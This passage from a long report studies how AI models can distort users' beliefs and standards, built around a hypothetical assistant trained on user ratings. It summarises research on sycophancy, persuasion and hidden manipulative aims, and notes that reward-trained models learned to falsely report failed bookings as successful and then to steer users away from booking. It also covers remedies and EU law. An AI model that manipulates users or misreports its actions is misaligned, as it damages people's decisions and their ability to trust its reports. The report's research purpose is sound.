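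The experiments had no neutral group, so part of each gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is a rough standard for who was at fault, and endorsement moved people away from it. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was at fault, so a participant who had behaved well might have been right to feel better after the conversation, and apologising might have been a mistake.

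In an exploratory analysis, the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This suggests they narrowed what people considered, as Maya's assistant might by asking only about her boredom. Participants still rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the AI for similar questions. Some called the AI "objective" or "fair".

Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to how far they thought they were in the right. If the same is true over several evenings, making Maya's assistant sound colder wouldn't help much as long as it kept endorsing her relief and dismissing her worries.

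### Persuasion and accuracy

People can also change their beliefs a lot for good reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers in a conspiracy theory to explain their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average compared with a group who talked to the AI about something else, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 99.2% of them true.

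This result is reassuring because the AI addressed people's own evidence, told them things that were true, and left them with more accurate beliefs. If we looked only at how far people's beliefs moved, it would seem more worrying than many of the results above. More accurate beliefs aren't enough by themselves, since somebody could frighten a person out of a false belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* shows that conversation with a model can also move people towards false beliefs.

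The largest experiments suggest that making AI models more persuasive can also make them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting models to present a lot of information quickly, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also reduced the accuracy of the models' claims.

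In one way, this is how persuasion ought to work, since people changed their minds when they heard more evidence. But nobody can check a dozen claims during a chat, so a listener has to take many of them on trust. Someone who reasons well from partly false claims may end up further from the truth, and measuring only the change of opinion would not distinguish that person from Costello's participants. A study of influence should therefore check the model's claims as well as the listener's conclusions.

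A good human persuader is a poor benchmark for the limit of acceptable influence, because how far a system moves people doesn't show whether it manipulated them. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, but it may simply have known more relevant facts. An assistant that moves people less than a debating champion could still be doing it entirely by flattery.

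### Rates in real conversations

Experiments show what a model can do to people under chosen conditions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, which gives some idea of how often something similar happens in ordinary use. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for each kind of distortion, from none to severe.

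Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. For example, an AI might confirm someone's delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in ten thousand.

These averages include programming, which made up about 40% of use and carried little risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. A developer whose product handles only personal decisions should probably expect a rate closer to 8%.

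The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found none of distorted value judgements, but they could see only one conversation at a time, and their method would have missed anyone who, like Maya, felt no regret.

The AI systems most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and they rarely made things up outright. Usually, the user asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. This pattern fits the experiments on sycophancy better than those in which a model has a hidden goal.

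The labels are imperfect. They fell within one severity level of a human rating over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, being off by one level can be a large mistake. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even rare false alarms could also make up much of the total flagged.

The finding that users gave more thumbs-up to conversations with potential for distortion comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted or made judgments against their own values. This is partly because the method used regret as a sign of such harm. Even so, it suggests that ratings can reveal harm only when users notice it.

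In the same sample, potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, since rates also rose within those topics. The researchers couldn't tell whether it came from changes in the models, in the users or in who leaves ratings.

### A trial for Maya's assistant

None of these studies tests whether training on ratings given a week later has taught the assistant to change people's standards, which Maya's developer needs to know. A trial could test this, but it would be wrong to experiment on people who are about to resign. The developer could instead recruit people who have thought about changing jobs but have no offer, and ask them to consider an invented one as if it were real. Each would get a file of facts about the secure job and the small firm, including the lost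 customer, and have four evenings to decide. The developer would randomly assign them to five groups.

| Group | What happens on the four evenings | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | People read the file and write down their thoughts | Shows how far people move by thinking alone |
| Neutral assistant | They talk with the model as it was before training on ratings | Shows the effect of talking to a chatbot |
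| Open advocate | The model says which side it will argue for and gives only true reasons they can check | Shows what honest persuasion looks like on the same measures |
| Trained assistant | They talk with the version trained on ratings | Shows the effect of that training |
| Deliberate steering | The model treats worries about money as fear and relief as insight | Shows whether the trial can detect this kind of influence |

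The neutral assistant is the most important comparison, because it differs from the trained one only in its training. Akbulut and colleagues had no neutral assistant group. The deliberate steering group tests whether the trial can detect steering at all. If it can't, finding no steering by the trained assistant doesn't show that there was none.

Before the first evening, everyone would say how likely they think the firm is to survive, how likely survival would have to be for them to join, what makes a decision like this a good one, and what kinds of news should change their minds. After the last evening, they would answer the same questions again and take several tests of reasoning.

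One test, which borrows from Marcoccia and colleagues, would mix questions that the file answers with questions that nobody could answer from it, such as whether the friend will be a good boss. People who reason well should answer the first kind correctly and say "I don't know" to the second. Another test would ask people to list the considerations on both sides. Readers who don't know which group each person was in would then count the important facts missing from each list.

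The most informative test would check whether people still respond to reasons. Everyone would receive one new fact. For half of each group, chosen at random, it would be bad news of a kind they had earlier said should matter, such as a second lost customer. For the others it would be irrelevant, such as a change of office furniture. Then

responsiveness = average fall in willingness to join after the bad news − average fall after the irrelevant news.

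Suppose willingness in the neutral group falls by 20 points after the bad news and 2 after the irrelevant news, while in the trained group it falls by 5 and 3. Responsiveness is then 18 in the neutral group and 2 in the trained group. If the trained group did lower their estimate of the firm's chances, they understood the news but no longer treated it as a reason, as we would expect if the assistant had changed their standard. Some people may have good grounds for caring less about the firm's prospects, so the developer should ask them to explain, and have the same independent readers judge whether the explanation gives a reason or only repeats the assistant's phrases.

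A week after the last evening, everyone would rate their decision and repeat the tests. The developer would then tell half of each group how their assistant had worked and show them their transcripts, with the replies about money and relief highlighted. A week later everyone would answer again, and then the other half would get the same explanation. Comparing the two halves separates the effect of disclosure from that of time, since some influences fade on their own. The open advocate's group needs disclosure too, because people may back away from a good argument just because they learn that a machine set out to persuade them.

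The table compares the trained assistant with the neutral one.

| Beliefs or standards | Tests of reasoning | After disclosure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | As good or better | Most people keep their view | Probably persuasion by reasons, especially if the open advocate's group looks similar |
| Moved | Worse | Many people change back | Strong evidence of manipulation |
| Moved | Worse | Most people keep their view | Probably manipulation that disclosure doesn't undo |
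| Moved | As good or better | Many people change back | Unclear, because they may distrust the source more than the reasons |
| Didn't move | Worse | Either | Damage to reasoning that a study of persuasion would miss |
| Didn't move | As good or better | Little change | Reassuring, but only if the trial detected the deliberate steering |

The third row is the hardest to act on, because these people have seen what the assistant did and still approve. But they didn't reason well on the tests, so the developer should give the test results more weight than their approval, though some of them may have changed their minds for reasons of their own.

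The trial would need about 350 people in each group, or 1,750 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who fail a test. Even a trial of that size could miss an assistant that steers only a few people, as the models trained on simulated users learned to do. If the assistant affected 2% of users, the failure rate might rise only from 30% to 32%, and detecting that would take more than 8,000 people per group. It would be cheaper to recruit extra people who say they usually follow advice and analyse them separately, provided the developer decides this before seeing the results.

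## Reducing the incentive to sway people's judgement

If the trial shows that Maya's assistant damages people's reasoning, the developer will probably want to stop training it on a rating it can influence. But the assistant can also influence several of the possible replacements in other ways.

### Choosing a different objective

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in the paper that describes Bob and the conspiracy theories. Three score the system by how the person's current, initial or final self would rate it, and all three can reward influence. The other five are below. In them, r_θ(t) is the rating a person in state of mind θ would give the system's action at step t, θₜ is the person's actual state of mind at that step, and "inaction" means that the system always does nothing.

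- Score by natural change. The self that the person would have become under inaction rates each step. The system maximises the expected value of Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · r_θ(t).
- Forbid influence. The system maximises the expected value of Σₜ r_θₜ(t), but may use only policies under which the person develops as they would have anyway: P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).
- Optimise one step. The system maximises r_θₜ(t) at the current step and ignores all later ones.
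- Privilege one self. The developer picks a state of mind θ*, and the system maximises the expected value of Σₜ r_θ*(t).
- Require agreement. The system may use a policy only if every self that the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction: EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ, where EU_θ is the expected total of r_θ(t). Among these policies, it picks one that no other beats for one self without being worse for another.

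Influence returns in two of the researchers' examples. The first is about Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. In the second, a news feed can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. A trusting reader rates clickbait higher at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the feed, and their later ratings fall. The researchers treat ordinary news as inaction here, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

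| Objective | What the system does to Derek | What the feed shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score by natural change | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Forbid influence | Leaves him alone | News |
| Optimise one step | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned, then news |
| Privilege the earlier self | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privilege the later self | Leaves him alone | News |
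| Require agreement | Leaves him alone | News |

Scoring a system by the preferences a person would have had without it fails because the person may no longer have those preferences. Without the system, Derek would never have tried poetry and would still long to, so the system would keep scoring well by those preferences even though Derek is now miserable. Similarly, a reader who had seen only news would still trust the feed and rate clickbait highly.

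Giving priority to one of a person's selves doesn't protect even that self. Serving the ambitious Derek, for example, turns him into somebody who hates poetry. Coherent extrapolated volition also gives priority to one state of mind, so it needs an answer to the same problem.

Forbidding influence works in both examples, but it is very restrictive. In most of the researchers' examples, the only policy it allows is inaction. If beliefs count as part of a person's state of mind, the assistant couldn't tell Maya that the small firm had lost its largest customer, because the news would change her beliefs. It is also unclear what inaction means for a chatbot, since silence is itself a response to someone who has asked for help.

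Requiring agreement is the most attractive of the five because it allows influence that every self would welcome. Its weakness is that any reachable self can veto an action. Tired Diana objects to nudges, so the AI trainer can't nudge her off the couch. The more ways a system could change someone, the more selves can object, so the rule restricts a very persuasive assistant the most. That may be a good thing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, the developer should reconsider whether to build the system.

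The rule can also allow bad methods. In an example the researchers admit is rather implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every self he could become rates this at least as highly as inaction, so the rule allows the assistant to frighten him. Yet Charlie's rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5 once he is anxious.

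### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove influence

Optimising one step is the extreme case of a short horizon. A short horizon prevents some influence, because a system that plans three messages ahead can't learn a campaign that takes ten. It can also remove the incentive to influence, as in Bob's case, where influence increases reward only from the third step. But it leaves out the later downsides of influence, which is why the one-step feed shows clickbait.

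A longer horizon includes those harms in the score. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon may also let a system learn how to make people addicted, which a system with a short horizon could not learn.

There may not be a safe length in between, either. In another of the researchers' examples, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

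| Steps counted | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is worthwhile at every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and at no other. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 16 steps would wrongly conclude that it is never worthwhile. In one constructed case, whether influence is worthwhile changes with each step added.

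When the gains from influence last, a long horizon strengthens the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for predictable settings where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the influenced person's average rating per step stays higher than the best average the system could get without influence, then influence always earns the system a higher total rating once the horizon is long enough.

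Maya's assistant gets only one score per decision, but it has several evenings to influence her before that score arrives. Counting scores therefore makes its horizon look shorter than it is.

### Removing the reward for changing someone

The developer could instead keep Maya's rating but stop the assistant from gaining by changing her standards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Someone's political beliefs might be an example. The paper's method rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

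In the earlier formula, R(o(m), θ(m)), the assistant's messages m affect Maya's score through both the outcome o and her state of mind θ. If θ now stands only for her standards, the path-specific score is

R(o(m), θ(m₀)),

where m₀ is what some trusted default assistant would have written. The developer also has to work out the outcome as if Maya had decided by the standards θ(m₀). A message that tells her about the lost customer can still raise the score by leading to a better decision. Teaching her that worry is only fear earns nothing, because the calculation treats her as if she had never learned it.

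The paper's example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant trained this way could adapt if Maya changed her standards for reasons of her own.

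The method requires the developer to separate the delicate part from the rest. If only Maya's standards count as delicate, the assistant can still gain by misleading her about facts. The developer must also estimate what her standards would have been under the default. Experiments can't reveal this without further assumptions, except for effects one step ahead, so the researchers suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how people normally change, or holding the person's initial state fixed. Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions is a version of the last option.

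The third assumption is stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They then test a case where the assumption fails, using a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

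Maya may not be stable in this sense. If the assistant learned its soothing manner from its training text, she could absorb the lesson about fear even though the assistant gained nothing by teaching it.

### Penalising predicted changes

A penalty on the change itself also covers changes that happen as side effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on users' past choices to predict, before release, how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designer is willing to trust.

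They use two rough standards for safety. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would develop with a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender at all. Training then maximises

r(uₜ) + r(u₀) + r(uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ),

where each term is the value of the same recommendations under the user's current, initial or random-recommender preferences. A recommender that makes people love something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

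In simulation, the penalty cut long-term engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The score under initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the score under random-recommender preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57. The total of the three rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive because the penalised recommender was trained to raise that total. The researchers describe the 30% loss of engagement as slight, but a company might disagree.

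Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead trained recommenders on their learned model of users, the penalty still raised the total, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, at 8.91 rather than the true 6.33, but its estimate for the penalised one was still higher.

The method assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices and has data from a varied set of earlier recommenders. The simulation also rewarded manipulation by design. For an assistant like Maya's, the harder problem is finding a safe shift. A recommender can use random recommendations as a baseline, but an assistant can't hold a conversation with random replies. If the developer uses Maya's initial standards as the baseline instead, the method penalises a good argument as heavily as flattery.

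### Changing the training data

A developer who can't change the objective can try to improve the training data instead. Williams and colleagues tried this in two ways while training models on simulated users' approval. The first was to mix in conversations from existing safety datasets. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those conversations made up as much as 75% of the training data. It could also make a harmful model look safer on standard tests.

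The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a harm scale from 1 to 5 with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits didn't reliably add up when combined.

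In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder to detect, because a traveller who was falsely told they had a ticket will find out at the airport, but one who decides to stay at home may never suspect anything.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases it let through. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed much of the problem. It would probably miss Maya's case too, since each of the assistant's replies looks kind when read alone.

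Giving approval less weight is simpler. In Meta's experiment, the version with a lower weight on predicted "Love" reactions lost much less helpfulness than the version with a higher weight. A lower weight weakens the incentive without removing it, and the company gives up some of the approval it wanted.

More recent work starts much earlier in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents a model first learned language from. Their larger model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens (word fragments). Models trained on the reflections from the beginning followed the values better, and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models given the reflections only near the end or models trained with harmful documents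 removed. In the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early over starting late grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one.

The reflections added only about 0.55% to the training text, but a developer who starts from somebody else's finished model can't use the method. The tests covered written values, dilemmas and attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, but not manipulation of users. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when later training didn't match the character they had built. Training on Maya's ratings could be such a mismatch, so the developer would have to repeat the trial afterwards.

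### Debate and second opinions

The remaining remedies help the person listening to the assistant rather than changing the assistant itself. One is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Debate is a good defence against the selective use of facts, because each side gains by revealing what the other leaves out.

The adviser ran five checks on the small firm and told Maya about only one, which it passed. A firm that will last passes all five, while a doomed firm has a 3/7 chance of passing each. An opponent arguing that Maya should stay would report any failed check, and a doomed firm fails at least one about 99% of the time. If the firm passed all five, the opponent would have no failure to report, and Maya could raise her estimate that it will last from 30% to about 97%.

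Debate works less well when the dispute is about standards. One model can argue that relief is insight and the other that prudence is maturity, and Maya may adopt the standard of whichever argues better. Training both models on her verdict gives both an incentive to influence her. Their efforts cancel out only if they are equally persuasive and neither standard is easier to argue for. Yudkowsky's warning about searching for convincing arguments also applies to each debater. Winning the debate does not show that a standard is right, so the developer should use debate to bring out facts and keep Maya's verdict out of the training data.

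An independent second opinion is easier to get, but another chatbot may not be independent. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, when forum users were in the wrong, chatbots sided with them 51% of the time. If two chatbots made this mistake independently, both would side with such a user 26% of the time. If they failed in the same cases, both would do so 51% of the time, and the second opinion would only make the user more confident. Maya should therefore describe her situation again without the first assistant's conclusions or phrases, preferably to a person or system that gains nothing from her approval.

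In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose technical systems for tracking where information comes from, which could help a person see whether two opinions rest on the same source. They also want AI agents' claims to be open to disproof. Neither proposal would do much about a warm tone, which can sway someone without making a claim.

### Warnings during the conversation

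The best evidence on warnings comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026). In this experiment, 488 people asked an AI for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Of these, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, DISARM warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and people could open a tag to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

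People who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards the belief the AI was promoting. Those who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less, and rated the advice as more biased, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.3. People's confidence rose by about 11 points whether or not they saw the warnings.

This is a large effect, but the warnings relied on information that no real product would have. The AI chose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When two researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than chance would predict. A real interface would miss some manipulation and flag some honest replies as manipulative.

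It is also unclear whether the warnings improved people's reasoning. Everybody talked to a manipulative AI, so somebody who rejected all its advice without thinking would count as a success. People with the warnings rated the AI lower on every measure of trust, including how capable it was, as we would expect if they had become suspicious of everything. But 28% of their messages disputed the substance of what it said, and only 5% challenged its motives. People who disputed the substance more often tended to be swayed less, though the link was weak and doesn't show that arguing back protected them.

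A better experiment would add an honest adviser and some false warnings. If accurate warnings stopped people from following bad advice but left them open to good advice, they would be helping people reason. If false warnings turned people against the honest adviser just as effectively, the warnings would be another influence that people accept without assessing. Smith and colleagues also worry that warnings could reassure people enough to keep them talking to a manipulative system when they should leave.

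### Comparing the remedies

No single method in this table is enough for Maya's assistant. The most promising combination is probably to use a path-specific score that protects her standards, give approval a low weight, get second opinions on the facts, and repeat the trial after each change.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it still permits | Useful influence it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by natural change | Gains from pleasing a self that the system created | Influence that the person's unchanged self would ask for | Growth beyond what would have happened anyway |
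| Forbid influence | Any change in how the person would have developed | Help that leaves the person's development unchanged | Teaching, and possibly news that changes someone's mind |
| Optimise one step | Campaigns that pay off only later | Clickbait and flattery that pay at once | Teaching that takes several steps |
| Privilege one self | Gains from pleasing any other self | Whatever the chosen self wants, even if it destroys that self | Changes that the chosen self would reject |
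| Require agreement | Results that any reachable self rates below inaction | Bad methods with results that every self accepts | Help that a single reachable self opposes |
| Path-specific score | Rewards for changing the protected part of a person | Side effects, and manipulation through unprotected beliefs | None outright, but improving someone's standards earns nothing |
| Penalty on predicted shifts | Large changes away from the chosen safe shifts | Manipulation that stays close to them or escapes the prediction | Fast changes of mind caused by good arguments |
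| Added safety data | Some openly harmful replies | Harm aimed at particular users, behind better test scores | Little, unless the model becomes too cautious |
| Filtering by an AI judge | Harm that the judge recognises | Borderline cases and subtler steering | Blunt advice that the judge mistakes for harm |
| Less weight on approval | Some of the pull towards pleasing people | Weaker forms of the same influence | Some improvements that users really wanted |
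| Debate | Omissions that an opponent can expose | A contest to change the judge's standards | Little, though it takes time |
| Independent second opinion | One adviser's particular slant | Errors that both advisers share | Little, unless the second adviser is worse |
| Warnings about tactics | Movement towards a hidden aim, if the warnings are accurate | Tactics that the detector misses | Good advice that a false warning discredits |

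## Applying laws and company rules against manipulation

Suppose Maya lives in Germany and complains to a regulator about her AI assistant. The law closest to her case is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of several conditions.

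### The elements of the EU ban

The ban applies to companies that sell or use an AI system with "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause somebody significant harm. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on each element in 2025, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

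**Technique.** Maya's assistant didn't lie to her, so its technique probably wasn't deceptive. Subliminal techniques usually involve something like images that flash past too quickly to notice, though the Commission's examples include drawing attention to one thing so that a person misses another. The assistant came fairly close to that by asking Maya about her boredom every evening and never about her savings. The best fit is "purposefully manipulative", which the Commission applies to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy.

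The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, so a technique that a system learned from human feedback can count even if nobody intended it. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. Maya's developer would probably rely on this exception, but its case would be weak if its own tests had shown the habit growing with each round of training and it had released the assistant anyway.

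Either an **objective or an effect** is enough. The objective can be the system's own, since under the Act, AI systems can have implicit objectives. The effect doesn't need to have fully happened, but there must be good evidence that the system can cause it.

**Impaired ability to make an informed decision.** The Commission says an informed decision requires some understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Maya understood her two jobs well enough, but she didn't know that training had favoured soothing replies because people who received them gave higher ratings. The Commission also counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as impairment. It borrows from EU consumer law the principle that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

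The developer could reply that this was lawful persuasion. The Commission allows emotional persuasion if it is open about the system's objectives and leaves people able to assess what they hear. It also accepts subliminal techniques in a language-learning app whose users have freely agreed to them. Maya agreed to talk about her job, but not to let the assistant teach her to ignore her worries.

Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. This test would work poorly for an assistant that encourages some people to leave their jobs and others to stay. The Commission lets authorities consider the effect on a particular person instead when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it was for Maya.

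**A decision not otherwise taken.** This element turns the problem of choosing a baseline into a legal one. It is not met if Maya would have left her job anyway, however badly the assistant behaved. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the app, but the enforcer needs only a plausible causal link.

**Significant harm.** The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the small firm fails and Maya loses her home, the harm is clearly significant. If she thrives at the firm, she has probably suffered no significant harm.

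This element is missing in one of the Commission's examples, where a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to make people give up smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A system can therefore manipulate people and still be legal under this article.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and the enforcer doesn't have to prove that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. But it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Someone who had just lost their job might qualify, but Maya has a secure job and would not. The Commission says loneliness doesn't count either.

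### Who enforces the ban after the 2026 amendment

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026. It delayed many duties for high-risk systems and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the wording of Article 5(1)(a) did not change.

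The amendment did change who would handle Maya's complaint. If the same company or corporate group built both the assistant and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility, with exceptions for some sectors. The same goes for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A German authority that suspected a violation in such a case could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have four months to reply whether it will do so. If the developer had built its assistant on another company's model, the case would normally stay with the national authority.

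According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Office's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and keep its data. It can also inspect the company's premises, bring in outside experts, or accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

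Access to the company's records matters a great deal, because Maya's transcripts alone would prove very little.

| What the enforcer has to show | Useful evidence in Maya's case |
|---|---|
| A manipulative technique that is more than incidental | Replies to many users who mentioned money or relief; the same test conversations before and after training; any internal warnings |
| An objective or effect of distorting behaviour | The training objective and the scores it gave to soothing replies; a randomised comparison with the assistant as it was before training on ratings |
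| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Tests of whether users still respond to news they had said should matter; what the company told users about how it scores the assistant |
| A decision not otherwise taken | What Maya wrote to friends before the first evening; the choices of similar people who used the neutral assistant |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Records of lost income, debt or illness; follow-up of other users; the company's own forecasts of harm |

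### What the ban misses

Suppose Maya stays in her job and keeps talking to the assistant for two years. She gradually comes to judge her choices about spending, friendships and health by whether they feel right. None of those choices is a disaster, and she is neither ill nor poor.

The ban can cover slow manipulation, because the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up unnoticed, counts cumulative effects, and doesn't require the harm to appear by any particular time. But the article protects people's standards of judgement only through the decisions that follow from them and the harm those decisions do. If Maya's standards change without a recognisable injury, the harm element is missing and the ban doesn't apply. Proof would also be difficult. Maya might testify for the company, and after two years nearly all her decisions reflect her new standards, so it would be hard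 to show which ones she would have made differently.

Another gap in the law concerns small losses spread over many people. If slightly worse decisions cost each of a million users €50 a year, together they lose €50 million a year. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A loss of €50 a year probably doesn't meet that standard.

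An enforcer could still look for the minority who were badly hurt. If a trial showed that users of the trained assistant were more likely to resign without savings, some of them could be expected to suffer serious financial harm, and the enforcer wouldn't need to prove that Maya was one of them. But the case would cover only the reckless resignations, and the change in everyone else's standards would remain legal.

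### The case for a narrow rule

The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedom and carries the highest fines. The difficulty of telling good influence from bad is another good reason for caution. An assistant that helped Maya see that she overestimates the danger of poverty because of her parents' bankruptcy would also change her standards, perhaps permanently. To permit that assistant and punish the other, an official would have to decide which ways of coming to care less about money are proper for a citizen. Governments have their own views about what citizens should value, so it would be unwise to give them much of this power.

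A vague ban would also affect assistants that do nothing wrong. If a company risked losing 7% of its turnover whenever a user changed their mind, it would probably stop its assistant from discussing careers or relationships, or make it heavily qualify every opinion. Maya would then lose the useful conversations too.

Defenders of a narrow ban can also point to other laws that cover manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act already strictly regulate manipulation that uses personal data or takes place on online platforms. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. The AI Act is also meant to leave room for ordinary business. Under *Recital 29*, common and legitimate practices such as lawful advertising are not in themselves harmful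 manipulation.

These laws give Maya limited help. Consumer law mainly protects decisions about transactions, such as whether to renew her subscription to the assistant, but leaving her employer isn't a purchase from the developer. Data protection law would help if the assistant had misused what it knew about her, but the assistant could have soothed her in much the same way using only what she typed.

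On balance, the case for keeping the ban narrow is persuasive as an argument against large fines for conduct that is hard to define. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to test assistants for slow influence and let outsiders check the results, because a mistaken test does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to such a duty. Companies choose whether to sign it, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that providers must always assess under the code. The others are cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

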